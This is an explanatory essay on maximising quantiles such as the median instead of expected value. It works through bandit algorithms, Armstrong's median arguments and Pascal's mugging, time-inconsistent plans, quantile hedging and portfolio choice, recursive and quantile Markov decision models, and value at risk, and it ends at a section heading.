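Contests with one prize also reward wide distributions. Suppose nine rivals each score uniformly at random between 0 and 100, and only the highest score wins. A contestant who reliably scores 60 wins about 1% of the time. One with a 20% chance of scoring 95, who otherwise scores 0, wins 12.6% of the time despite an average score of 19. Coming last is no worse than coming second, so the contestant can ignore how low a failed attempt scores.

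The best-developed use of upper quantiles is in learning by trial and error. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants the highest expected total. If it always plays the machine with the best record so far, an unlucky start may make it abandon the best machine for good. Kaufmann (2012), in *Un point de vue bayésien pour des algorithmes de bandits plus performants*, describes the usual remedy as "act as if the best possible model was the true model".

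*On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier, 2012) introduced the Bayes-UCB rule, which applies this idea with quantiles. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each machine's average payout and updates it after every play. It then plays the machine whose distribution has the highest upper quantile. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the probability above the quantile is of order 1/t at play t, so τ is around 0.99 at the hundredth play and 0.999 at the thousandth. As τ rises, the quantile of a neglected machine also rises, and the agent eventually tries that machine again.

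Suppose one machine has paid out on 60 of 100 plays and another on 2 of 4. If the agent starts with no view about either machine, the expected payout rates are 60% and 50%. With τ fixed at 0.95 for simplicity, the upper quantiles are 68% and 81%, so the agent plays the less familiar machine. If that machine doesn't pay out on the next two plays, its quantile falls to 66% and the agent switches to the first.

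In the long run, the rule does about as well as any rule can. Researchers measure a bandit rule by its regret, the expected payout lost by following the rule instead of always playing the best machine. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that under any rule that performs well on every such problem, the number of plays of each inferior machine must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of total plays. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, proved that a slight variant of Bayes-UCB achieves this minimum growth for a broad class of payout distributions and starting beliefs. With logarithmic growth, going from a thousand plays to a million only doubles the number of mistaken plays.

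Bayes-UCB ranks machines by a quantile of expected values, the same objective that led the agent to choose the option worth −1,000 under seven models out of ten. But Bayes-UCB is used for repeated choices, so the agent can learn from a mistake and choose differently in later rounds. Suppose the agent faces the ten-model choice repeatedly and one trial reveals which models are right. Trying the first option once has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1,010 = 707 and an expected gain of 0.3 in each round, so the trial is worthwhile only if there are at least 2,357 rounds. If the seven models gave the option 0 instead of −1,000, 24 rounds would be enough. If a bad result ended the game, there would be no later rounds to make up for the loss.

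In best-of-many attempts, one-prize contests and bandit problems, failures do little harm or the agent can correct them. Maximising an upper quantile is then a practical way to raise an expected value, such as the expected best result or the expected total reward. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) makes a similar distinction within one algorithm. Changing a single setting makes the algorithm seek uncertainty when it can explore online and learn from what it tries, or avoid uncertainty when it must learn from a fixed dataset. *Seek Upside Risk* recommends choosing by a 95% upper confidence bound in everyday situations where a failure does very little harm, such as meeting new people, but warns that some choices hide large downsides.

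### Armstrong's case for the median

The strongest attraction of maximising the median is that tiny chances of enormous rewards don't affect the choice. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a small sum, say 5, and promises a vast reward in return. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he is honest. An expected-value maximiser pays if the promised reward is above 5 trillion, and the stranger can name any number he likes. A median maximiser refuses however large the number is, because paying almost certainly just loses the 5.

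In *Median utility rather than mean?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2015) used cases like this to defend the median. His second argument is that the median can be used to value gambles that have no mean. The Cauchy distribution, for example, is bell-shaped but has such heavy tails that it has no mean, while its median is the centre. The earlier game that pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, known as the St Petersburg game, is a similar case.

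Armstrong's third argument is that a median maximiser behaves sensibly in ordinary life if it judges whole policies. It should list every policy that it could follow across all its decisions and choose the one with the best median result. The mean and median of any distribution with a finite variance differ by at most one standard deviation:

|mean − median| ≤ E|X − median| ≤ E|X − mean| ≤ standard deviation.

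The first inequality holds because the distance from the mean to any point is at most the average distance from the outcomes to that point. The second holds because the median minimises the average distance to the outcomes. The third holds because squaring the distances before averaging gives large ones more weight. When an agent takes n similar and independent gambles, the expected total grows in proportion to n but the standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so the gap between the mean and the median becomes small relative to the total.

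One of Armstrong's examples is a deal that costs £q and pays £1 with probability p. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.3, the deal gains £0.10 on average, but a median maximiser refuses a single deal because it would probably lose money. Offered 100 such deals in advance, it takes 99, because the median number of wins is 40 with either 99 or 100 deals and skipping the last one saves £0.30. Its expected gain is only £0.10 less than an expected-value maximiser's.

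This argument supports the mean at least as much as the median. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao also considers a series of decisions, and argues that all but the most risk-averse agents would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If the two rules agree over a long series, the case for the median depends on the rare, extreme decisions where they still differ.

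Armstrong accepts that a median maximiser will pay Pascal's mugger if it meets enough independent muggers, and he thinks it should. If each mugger has a one in a trillion chance of being honest, it would have to pay about 700 billion of them before it was more likely than not that at least one was honest. One commenter objected that they could not afford to pay even a billion muggers.

An agent can refuse the mugger in narrower ways. Monton (2019) argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, which departs much less from expected utility than ignoring everything in the worse half of cases. Another option is to keep expected utility and give the utility function an upper limit. Houshalter, who presents the median as only a first attempt at an alternative, objects in the post *Against Expected Utility* that a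 limit makes the agent indifferent to large and likely gains. In the post's example, utility levels off at around 1,000 lives, so the agent prefers saving 1,000 people for certain to a 99% chance of saving 2,000.

Commenters replied that Houshalter had set the limit far too low. If the utility of saving lives levels off at a billion lives, the agent takes the 99% chance of saving 2,000. It also values the mugger's offer at no more than a thousandth of a life, however many lives he promises. Houshalter's objection still applies near a billion lives, where the agent would hardly care about saving more.

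Armstrong's slogan is that a median maximiser "will expect to win", while a mean maximiser "will win in expectation". Expecting to win is not always the better aim. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger, and a rescuer can either save one of them at random or take a 1% chance of saving them all. A median maximiser would save one. But the gamble raises each person's chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%, so all of them have reason to want it. Both *Expected Utility Maximization* and *On expected utility, part 2* defend choosing options that will predictably lose.

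### Seatbelts, insurance and catastrophe

Armstrong uses seatbelts to test median maximisation. Suppose each car journey has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that kills anyone not wearing a seatbelt, and wearing one is a trivial nuisance. Someone who never wears a seatbelt has a 33% chance of dying over 400,000 journeys. Their median outcome is still to survive and avoid the nuisance, so a median maximiser never wears one. Armstrong calls this ridiculous and blames it on considering seatbelts in isolation from other choices.

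Armstrong therefore adds the other small risks of a lifetime, such as crossing the road without looking. If an agent faced three million occasions that each carried a one-in-a-million risk of death, and took no precautions, it would have a 95% chance of dying from one of them. Death would be its median outcome, so it takes precautions on about 2.3 million of the occasions. These are most of the precautions that an expected-utility maximiser who greatly valued its life would take. But Armstrong concedes that the agent stops adding precautions as soon as its chance of dying is just under 50%.

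The agent's risk of death falls further if it also considers injuries. If it treats any injury as worse than any amount of nuisance, it accepts just under a 50% chance of being hurt at all. If only one in a hundred accidents is fatal and the same precautions prevent both injury and death, its chance of death falls to about 0.7%.

The objection from the comments is that the precautions that prevent injury may differ from those that prevent death. If one policy leaves a 49% chance of light injury and another leaves a 49% chance of death, and they are otherwise the same, a median maximiser is indifferent between them. If the deadly policy costs a penny less, the agent prefers it. The agent has no reason to limit harm within the worse half of its outcomes. For the same reason, a patient who maximises the median and whose illness is fatal without treatment would refuse an unpleasant treatment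 that works in 40% of cases, because the median outcome is death either way.

House insurance is a more ordinary example from the same exchange. If a house has a 10% chance of burning down over its owner's lifetime, a median maximiser with no other uncertainty will pay nothing to insure it. Armstrong answers that we should look at all of the owner's financial decisions together. That helps, as the commenter partly granted, because an unlikely loss can shift the median when there is uncertainty about everything else.

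But judging decisions together helps less when the possible loss is large. Suppose the owner's other wealth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50,000. A 10% chance of losing 5,000 lowers the median by about 500, which matches the expected loss. A 10% chance of losing a house worth 300,000 lowers it by only about 7,000, although the expected loss is 30,000. The median would be no lower if the house were worth ten times as much. The agent would therefore pay about the right amount to insure against small losses but too little to insure against large ones, which people most need to insure.

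Catastrophes are the extreme case of what a quantile maximiser can ignore. One commenter imagined a policy with three possible outcomes: one pony, two ponies, or a universe converted into paperclips. The median outcome is one pony. Armstrong replied that the median still approaches the mean as the number of choices grows. That reply is weak here because the averaging depends on many separate gambles of similar size, and a catastrophe that ends the series leaves no later successes to offset it.

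In the post, Armstrong acknowledges that some rare outcomes may be so good or bad that they should count for more than their rank implies. He suggests adding hypothetical choices to the agent's real ones so that these outcomes count. But choosing the right hypothetical choices requires knowing how bad the catastrophe is, and using the median was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

The most damaging reply in the comments compares wearing a seatbelt with paying the mugger. In a single choice, refusing either one brings a small, certain saving but gives up a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, so a median maximiser refuses both for the same reason. It is right to refuse the mugger, but it does so without considering anything that distinguishes his offer from a seatbelt. An agent with bounded utility can treat the two differently, because it can value its life highly enough to buckle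 up and still limit how much utility it assigns to anything the mugger offers.

### The mean of quantiles

A day after his first post, Armstrong proposed a compromise in *Mean of quantiles* (2015). The agent averages the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, or more generally the n − 1 quantiles that divide the distribution into n equal parts:

Mₙ = (Q₁⸝ₙ + Q₂⸝ₙ + … + Q₍ₙ₋₁₎⸝ₙ) / (n − 1).

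Armstrong suspected that Mₙ approaches the mean as n grows. A commenter, gjm, explained that this happens because the mean is the area under the quantile curve from 0 to 1, and Mₙ approximates that area with n − 1 points. For the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, the quantiles on either side of the centre cancel, so Mₙ equals the centre. Armstrong and gjm agreed that Mₙ may have no limit for lopsided distributions. It was also unclear whether the limit for a sum of two gambles would equal the sum of their limits, as it does for means.

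With n = 4, the rule handles the opening gamble well. A 26% chance of 101 and a 74% chance of losing a million has quartiles of −1,000,000, −1,000,000 and 101, so the rule values it at −666,633 and the agent takes the sure 100. But if the chance of losing falls to 24%, all three quartiles are 101 and the agent accepts the gamble. In general, the rule ignores a worst outcome whose probability is below 1/n.

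Raising n lowers this cut-off for good and bad outcomes alike. To notice a one-in-a-million chance of dying on a single car journey, the agent needs an n of at least a million. It will then also pay a mugger whose chance of being honest is two in a million, provided he promises enough. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent pays Pascal's mugger when n is large. The rule therefore resembles Monton's proposal to ignore small probabilities, and shares the problem of where to put the cut-off. Houshalter's earlier compromise, which takes the median of the averages of many random samples, has a similar cut-off. With 100 outcomes in each sample, it mostly ignores events with a probability below about 0.7%.

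Several commenters pointed to similar averages in statistics, such as John Tukey's trimean, which gives the median twice the weight of each quartile. Statisticians value these measures because a few wild observations can't distort them, and Rostek counts the same robustness among the advantages of quantile maximisation. But while a wild observation in data may be a recording error, an extreme outcome in a decision could really happen, even if the decision rule ignores it.

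Another commenter, Lumifer, asked what would make one compromise better than another. Houshalter answered that this is somewhat subjective and depends on what people want from the whole distribution. Whatever n we choose, the average depends on the distances between outcomes. The best reason for using a quantile was that the median requires only a ranking of outcomes, and the mean of quantiles loses that advantage.

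## Quantile maximisation over time: all-or-nothing bets and abandoned plans

A quantile maximiser that makes several choices in a row may not stick to its own plan. Suppose a median maximiser has a 40% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise chooses between 10 for sure and a 70% chance of 100. At the start, it plans to take the 10. That plan yields 10 in 60% of cases, so its median is 10. A plan to gamble yields 100 in only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of cases, so its median is 0. But if the agent reaches the choice, the gamble has a 70% chance of success and therefore a median of 100, so the agent gambles.

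A plan can fail in just under 50% of cases without lowering its median outcome. At the start, the first stage has a 40% chance of failing, and the gamble would add another 18 percentage points, for a total of 58%. Once the first stage has succeeded, the agent applies the 50% limit only to the remaining risk, and the gamble's 30% chance of failure is below it.

A naive agent therefore carries out the plan with a median of 0. A sophisticated agent foresees this and would pay 9 in advance to have the gamble removed, which would leave it 1 ahead in 60% of cases and so give a median of 1. An expected-value maximiser would gamble from either standpoint, and would never pay to remove an option that raises its expected payoff from 6 to 42.

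### Reaching a target

When a plan has a finite number of possible outcomes, its τ-quantile is at least x exactly when its chance of reaching x is above 1 − τ. A median maximiser therefore seeks the highest target it can reach more often than not. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, turned this into an algorithm for Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated choice in which each action brings a reward and moves the agent to a new state with known probabilities. The algorithm picks a target and finds the policy most likely to reach it. If the chance is above 1 − τ, it tries a higher target, and otherwise a lower one. Each round halves the range, so it takes ten rounds to locate a target between 0 and 1,000 to within 1.

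Each round applies Manski's utility-mass rule, the special case of expected utility that maximises the chance of passing a target. Under that rule, missing the target by a little is as bad as losing everything, and money beyond the target is worthless, so it can make sense to stake everything at once.

A gambler has 25 and needs 100, in a casino where every bet doubles the stake with probability 40% and otherwise loses it. Under bold play, he stakes all he has and, if he wins, stakes it all again, which gives him a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of reaching 100. If he bets 25 at a time until he has either 100 or nothing, his chance is 12.3%, and with bets of 5 it is 0.2%. The casino keeps a fifth of every stake on average, so he does best by staking as little as possible in total. On average, he stakes a total of 45 under bold play and about 124 with bets of 5.

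A median maximiser would refuse any single bet in this casino, since it would probably lose. But suppose it has 75 and can make two bets. It can plan to stake 25, then stop if it wins or stake its remaining 50 if it loses. This plan ends with 100 in 64% of cases (40% + 0.6 × 40%) and with nothing in the rest. The median payoff is 100, so the agent prefers the plan to keeping its 75, although the expected payoff is only 64.

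The agent won't follow this plan unless it can commit to it in advance. After losing the first bet it has 50, and the second bet would probably leave it with nothing, so it keeps the 50. A naive agent therefore ends with 100 in 40% of cases and 50 in 60%. Its median is 50, which is lower than the 75 it would have had without betting. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not make the second bet, so it declines the first and keeps its 75.

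An agent with a high τ can make the opposite mistake and fail to stop. Gilbert and colleagues describe a choice between a sure reward of 1, which ends the game, and a gamble with a 10% chance of gaining 1 and playing again. If the gamble fails, the agent loses 1 and the game ends. Each reward counts for 90% as much as it would have a step earlier. For an agent that maximises the 0.95-quantile, the best plan is to gamble once and, after a win, take the sure reward, which gives a quantile of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. But after a win the agent faces the same choice again, so a naive agent gambles again. Gambling every time gives a quantile of 0.1, which is worse than taking the sure 1 at the start.

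Following the philosopher Edward McClennen, Gilbert and colleagues list three responses to such reversals. The agent can choose afresh at every step, stick to its original plan, or pick a plan that compromises between its earlier and later preferences. Their algorithm sticks to the original plan.

If the odds favour the gambler and he has unlimited time, small bets are better than bold ones. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, someone who starts with 25 and bets 1 at a time is almost certain to reach 100 eventually. A deadline can make bold play necessary again. With only two bets, he can reach 100 only by staking everything on both. Investors often have favourable odds and a fixed date too.

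### Quantile hedging

The same reasoning applies to financial obligations. Suppose a bank has sold a call option, which obliges it to pay the amount by which a share's price exceeds a set level on a given date. In the standard model of share prices, the bank can cover this payment with certainty by trading the share, provided it starts with enough capital. Föllmer and Leukert (1999), in *Quantile hedging*, find the trading strategy with the highest probability of covering the payment when the bank starts with less.

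To find it, the seller considers the probability of each possible market outcome and the cost of covering the payment in that outcome. The seller first covers the outcomes that add the most probability per unit of capital, and continues until the money runs out. This applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about designing the most powerful test with a given rate of false alarms. The strategy covers the full payment in the chosen outcomes and none of it in the others.

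If the share's average growth is modest relative to its volatility, the seller abandons the outcomes in which the share price ends highest. These are the most expensive to cover because the seller owes the most in them. In Föllmer and Leukert's example, a seller who accepts a 1% chance of falling short needs 25% less capital, one who accepts 5% needs 51% less, and one who accepts 10% needs 67% less. The example assumes an extremely volatile share over a long time, so the figures are illustrative. In the 1% case, the seller leaves the option uncovered if the share ends above roughly 1,570 times its starting price, and would then owe more than 1,500 times the starting price with nothing set aside.

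Föllmer and Leukert acknowledge that their method can be criticised for ignoring the size of the shortfall. They show how to replace the all-or-nothing objective with a loss that grows with the shortfall, which would give the seller a reason to keep some protection against the largest payments.

### An investor who keeps reconsidering

Föllmer and Leukert's seller follows one strategy to the end, whereas *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2021) studies an investor who can reconsider at every moment. The investor trades continuously, dividing its wealth between a safe asset and several risky ones to maximise a quantile of its wealth at a fixed final date. Prices follow the Black-Scholes model, in which average returns and volatilities are known in advance but price movements are random.

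The investor can't bind its future selves, so He and colleagues treat those selves as players in a game. A strategy is an equilibrium if the investor never gains by departing from it for a moment and then returning to it. An agent that plans this way is called sophisticated. The analysis covers affine strategies, in which the amount in risky assets is a sum plus a proportion of wealth, both of which can change over time but not with wealth. Examples are investing half of one's wealth and always holding 1,000 in shares.

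Take the case of one risky asset. Let b be its average return above the safe rate, σ its volatility, v the constant share of wealth in the asset and h the time left. Measured relative to the safe asset, the τ-quantile of the logarithm of wealth growth is

(bv − ½σ²v²)h + σv√h × Φ⁻¹(τ).

Φ⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile of a standard bell curve, which is −0.67 for τ = 0.25, 0 for the median and 0.67 for τ = 0.75. The first term, the drift, is proportional to h, while the second, which comes from volatility, is proportional to √h, so volatility dominates over short periods.

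Suppose b is 8% a year, σ is 20%, and the investor holds only this asset. For a top-quartile maximiser, drift contributes 0.06 over a year and volatility contributes 0.135. Over a single trading day, the volatility term is about 36 times the drift term. Near the final date, this investor therefore cares almost entirely about volatility and wants as much of it as possible, while an investor with τ = 0.25 wants none.

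He and colleagues proved that the affine equilibria depend on τ as follows:

- **τ above 1/2.** No affine equilibrium exists, because the investor always wants more risk.
- **τ below 1/2.** The only equilibrium is to hold no risky assets at any time.
- **τ equal to 1/2.** The investor chooses a guaranteed minimum, or floor, below its initial wealth. It keeps that amount in the safe asset and puts the rest in the Kelly portfolio.

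The Kelly portfolio maximises long-run growth or, equivalently, the expected logarithm of wealth. The median investor chooses it because Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, which leaves only the drift to maximise, and the drift is largest at v = b/σ². In the example, v = 0.08/0.04 = 2, so the investor borrows an amount equal to its wealth and puts everything in shares.

The result for τ below 1/2 is surprising when the investor has decades to go, because drift dominates over long periods. In the example, an investor with τ = 0.25 that could fix its share of risky assets in advance would hold some if the final date were more than 2.8 years away. But it knows that it will sell all its risky assets near the end. Just before that point, any remaining risk would last only briefly, so volatility would again dominate and it would sell then too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment, back to the start.

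He and colleagues therefore conclude that the median is the only viable case. A small change in τ can change behaviour sharply, since an investor with τ = 0.49 holds no shares, while a median investor with no floor borrows to buy them. However, the theorem doesn't rule out more complicated equilibria outside the affine strategies.

Maximising the median also leaves the investor to choose the floor. With initial wealth 100 and one year to go, the median of final wealth is 108.3 with a floor of 0 and 101.7 with a floor of 80. He and colleagues show that a lower floor gives a higher median at every time and at every level of wealth that both strategies can reach. They suggest treating the floor as a second measure of risk attitude, alongside τ. But an investor that cared only about the median would choose the lowest floor allowed, so the reason for choosing a higher one has to come from some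 other concern.

An expected-utility maximiser with the utility function log(wealth − floor) would invest exactly as the median investor does in equilibrium. This equivalence, which He and colleagues could prove only for the market they studied, weakens the support their model gets from household data. In those data, richer households tend to hold a larger share of their wealth in risky assets. Their model predicts this because a fixed floor matters less as wealth grows. With a floor of 50, the investor puts half its wealth in the Kelly portfolio when it has 100, and three quarters when it has 200. Expected utility with the logarithmic function makes the same prediction, so the data don't support one model over the other.

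### Committed and naive investors

An investor that can commit to a plan can achieve a much higher median outcome, but it takes a very large risk. Under the plan that maximises the median at the start, the investor ends with either a fixed sum or its floor, with equal probability. If there is no floor, it ends with either a fixed sum or nothing.

The fixed sum is large because the investor buys claims that pay only when the market does well, and these are cheap. Risky assets earn more than the safe one on average, so such a claim costs less than its probability of paying. The discount depends on the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by volatility, which is 0.08/0.20 = 0.4 in the example. With a year to go, a claim that pays 1 in the better half of market outcomes costs Φ(−0.4) = 0.345, where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An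 investor who spends all its wealth on these claims ends with 1/0.345 = 2.90 times that wealth if the market finishes in the better half, and nothing otherwise. Under the Kelly portfolio, its median would be 1.08 times its initial wealth.

He and colleagues count 2.90 as the median of this plan, although half the outcomes are 0. Under the definition used in the earlier examples, an exactly even bet has a median of 0, so the investor has to win slightly more than half the time. The median can still be as close to 2.90 as the investor likes. For example, a 51% chance of 2.83 has a median of 2.83.

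The same construction works for other quantiles. With Sharpe ratio θ and T years remaining, the winning sum is 1/Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − τ) − θ√T) times initial wealth. The table compares these committed plans with the affine equilibria over one year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and no floor. Strictly, the chance of winning must again be slightly higher than shown.

| τ | Committed plan | Affine equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
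| 0.05 | 95% chance of 1.12, otherwise nothing | no risky assets |
| 0.25 | 75% chance of 1.64, otherwise nothing | no risky assets |
| 0.50 | 50% chance of 2.90, otherwise nothing | Kelly portfolio |
| 0.75 | 25% chance of 7.08, otherwise nothing | none exists |

Commitment makes a large difference in the two rows for low τ. Investors with τ = 0.05 or 0.25 hold no shares if they keep reconsidering, but if they can commit to a plan, they accept a 5% or 25% chance, respectively, of losing everything within a year.

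Under the committed plan, the investor takes more risk relative to its wealth as it falls behind, and less as it approaches the winning sum. Because this plan caps the investor's wealth and can require unlimited holdings of risky assets, He and colleagues prefer the equilibrium strategy.

The median investor also soon comes to prefer a different plan. Halfway through the year, the original plan is more likely than not to succeed only if wealth has risen by at least 13%. If wealth hasn't changed, the plan has a 45% chance of paying 2.90, so its median payoff is 0, and the investor would rather aim for 2.57, which it has a 50% chance of reaching. If wealth has risen to 1.5, the plan has a 63% chance of paying 2.90, but the investor would prefer a 50% chance of 3.86.

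A naive investor tries to maximise its median wealth at every moment, so it keeps moving its target in this way. It always wants an even chance of a large win and never settles for a gain it has already made. It holds 2.7 times the Kelly amount of risky assets at the start of the year, 7.6 times a month before the end, and 32 times a day before the end. In the example, that last position is about 64 times its wealth. He et al. proved that, as the final date approaches, the multiple grows without limit and median wealth falls to the floor, or to zero if there is no floor.

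### Applying the quantile period by period

One way to remove the inconsistency is to change what the agent maximises. In de Castro and Galvao (2019), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, the agent applies the quantile one period at a time. As Liu and colleagues write it, the value of a situation under the best action is

value now = utility now + δ × Q_τ(value next period),

where δ is the discount factor. The agent works backwards from the future. Each period's value already includes the best later choices, so the agent has no reason to revise its plan when it gets there. De Castro and Galvao prove that these preferences are dynamically consistent. De Castro, Galvao and da Siva Nunes (2025), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, extended the model to cases in which random shocks as well as choices determine the agent's next situation.

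In the opening example, the recursive median agent values the choice between 10 and the gamble at 100, because the gamble has a median of 100. At the start, it has a 60% chance of reaching that choice, so it values the whole tree at 100. It plans to gamble and later does so. But its chance of getting 100 is only 42%, so it values the tree at an amount it will probably not receive.

This is the difficulty described earlier with evaluating a compound lottery one stage at a time. The gap between the median of medians and the overall median can grow with every stage.

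Suppose that in each of twenty periods an agent can gain 1 by accepting a 40% risk of losing everything for good. A recursive median maximiser accepts every time, because it is more likely than not to survive each period. Its chance of surviving all twenty is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. A median maximiser that judged the whole sequence would accept only one of these risks, since two would leave it with a 36% chance of survival. Even with a lower τ of 0.25, the recursive agent would accept a 24% risk in every period, and its chance of surviving all twenty would be 0.4%.

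The same agent ignores windfalls that are almost certain to come eventually. If each of the twenty periods brings a 40% chance of a windfall, a recursive median maximiser gives the windfalls no value, although it has a 99.996% chance of getting at least one. Armstrong's defence of the median does not apply to the recursive model, because it depended on judging whole policies, so that many small chances would add up.

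The recursive agent's choices also depend on how we divide time into periods. A median maximiser that looks a year ahead rejects a 64% risk of ruin over that year. One that looks only half a year ahead accepts two successive 40% risks, which combine to the same 64%. By the earlier formula, if shares have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, an investor with τ = 0.25 buys them only if its periods are longer than about 2.8 years, so with yearly periods it never buys any.

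Economists can also use the recursive quantile model to estimate an agent's risk aversion separately from its willingness to move consumption from one year to another. In standard expected utility, the curvature of the utility function determines both. In the recursive quantile model, τ alone determines risk aversion, and the utility function determines the willingness to move consumption. The model can help describe how households save even if nobody would choose to follow it through twenty risks of ruin.

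### Letting the target quantile change

The other repair keeps the original objective, a quantile of the final total, and changes what the agent does along the way. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) gives an algorithm that finds the best plan for any τ. In one of its examples, a doctor choosing treatments for a cautious patient might maximise the 0.1-quantile of total health improvement.

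The algorithm works backwards, like the recursive model, but at each state it calculates the best achievable value for every quantile instead of one. At the choice between 10 and the gamble, the best value is 10 for quantiles up to 0.3, because the gamble pays nothing in 30% of cases. For higher quantiles, the best value is 100. In the branch where the agent gets nothing, the value is 0 for every quantile.

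The next step combines the branches. We can think of τ as a budget of bad outcomes that the agent may ignore. The algorithm always spends the budget on the branch with the lowest value, since that is what holds the overall quantile down. In the opening example, it works as follows:

1. The lowest value is 0, in the branch that pays nothing. Ignoring that branch entirely costs 0.4, so the plan's overall value is 0 for τ up to 0.4.
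2. The lowest remaining value is 10, at the choice. It applies up to the 0.3-quantile there, which costs 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The overall value is therefore 10 for τ above 0.4 and up to 0.58.
3. For τ above 0.58, the overall value is 100.

A median maximiser starts with a target quantile of 0.5. Subtracting the 0.4 probability of the branch that pays nothing leaves 0.1. The agent reaches the choice in 60% of cases, so its target quantile there is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. This is below 0.3, so it takes the 10, as planned. A top-quartile maximiser has a target of (0.75 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 0.58 at the choice, which is above 0.3, so it gambles, also as planned.

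The target quantile is therefore all the agent needs to know about the past. According to Li and colleagues, it falls after good results, which makes the agent more conservative, and rises after bad ones. In the casino example, a median maximiser that loses its first bet raises its target above 0.6. It then stakes its remaining 50, whereas an agent that reset its target to 0.5 would keep it.

Calculating a value for every quantile takes more work than calculating one average. When rewards are whole numbers, the work depends on how many different totals are possible and stays manageable. With other rewards, the number of cases to store can grow exponentially, so Li and colleagues suggest keeping only a fixed set of quantiles, perhaps 10,000.

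They also offer a new definition of time consistency that quantiles satisfy. Suppose that, whatever the outcome of the first stage, one policy then has at least as high a τ-quantile as another for every τ. Then it also has at least as high a τ-quantile at the start. This guarantee is weak because its condition amounts to first-order stochastic dominance, and the difficult cases are those in which neither option dominates. In the opening example, the sure 10 is better for quantiles up to 0.3 and the gamble is better above that, so the guarantee does not apply.

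The algorithm produces the committed plan in a form that an agent can follow one step at a time. The agent still needs a reason to use its inherited target when it could start again from 0.5. One answer is to let the agent's preferences depend on its past. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) develops a general theory of such agents and works out the least they need to remember to plan consistently. But the theory assumes as an axiom that the agent agrees with its future self, and a median maximiser violates this axiom when it resets its target.

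An agent that keeps its inherited target must let past risks affect its choice. If the first stage had carried a 10% rather than a 40% chance of getting nothing, the median maximiser's target at the choice would have been 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, and it would have gambled. Two such agents with the same τ, wealth and options can therefore choose differently because one ran a greater risk earlier, even though both avoided the bad outcome.

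## Value at risk and tail averages as measures of loss

Banks have used quantiles since the 1990s to measure how much they could lose. The 95% value at risk of a position is the 0.95-quantile of its losses over a fixed period, so losses exceed it in at most 5% of cases. For example, a position that loses 10 in 3% of cases, 4 in another 7% and nothing otherwise has a 95% value at risk of 4.

According to *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001), the US Securities and Exchange Commission required banks and other large companies to report their exposure to market risk from 1997, and accepted value at risk as one way of doing so. The same paper reports that from January 1998 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, allowed large banks to use value at risk to calculate the capital they must hold against market losses. In 2012–2013, the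 committee endorsed expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, as an alternative, according to *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (John Armstrong and Brigo, 2017). Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, saw regulators moving from value at risk towards expected shortfall, but expected the two to coexist for some time.

Value at risk can serve as an objective or as a limit. An agent that minimises its 95% value at risk is, apart from exact ties, a quantile maximiser with τ = 0.05, so it accepts a loss of any size if the probability of that loss is below 5%. A bank under a value-at-risk limit maximises something else, such as profit or expected utility, while keeping its value at risk below a set amount. The bank may care a great deal about losses beyond the quantile, so the limit's effect depends on what the bank maximises.

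### Diversification

Suppose a bond loses 100 with a 4% chance and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% value at risk is 0. Two such bonds from independent issuers have a 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% chance of at least one default, so the pair's value at risk is 100. Two bonds from the same issuer lose 200 with a 4% chance, so their value at risk is 0. Using two issuers raises value at risk from 0 to 100, although it lowers the chance of losing 200 from 4% to 0.16%.

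The gap grows with the number of bonds. An investor with 100 bonds from 100 independent issuers has a value at risk of 700, while an investor with 100 bonds from one issuer has a value at risk of 0 and a 4% chance of losing 10,000.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. With losses counted as positive numbers, they are:

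- **Monotonicity.** If one position never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- **Cash invariance.** Adding a certain loss of c to a position raises its risk by c.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling a position doubles its risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk has the first three properties but not subadditivity, because the bonds' combined value at risk, 100, is more than the sum of their separate values, 0 + 0. Without subadditivity, a supervisor can't put an upper bound on a firm's risk by adding up the figures for its departments.

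Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Subadditivity re–examined*, Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) found that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and saw no reason to adopt a more complicated measure just to guarantee the property. If two independent positions have losses that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, each has a value at risk of 16.4 and the pair has 23.3, well below the sum of 32.9. The bonds behave differently because each has one large loss whose probability is just under the cut-off. Such positions may be rare in an ordinary portfolio, but an agent trying to lower its value at risk has a reason to look for them.

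### Sharing a loss until it disappears

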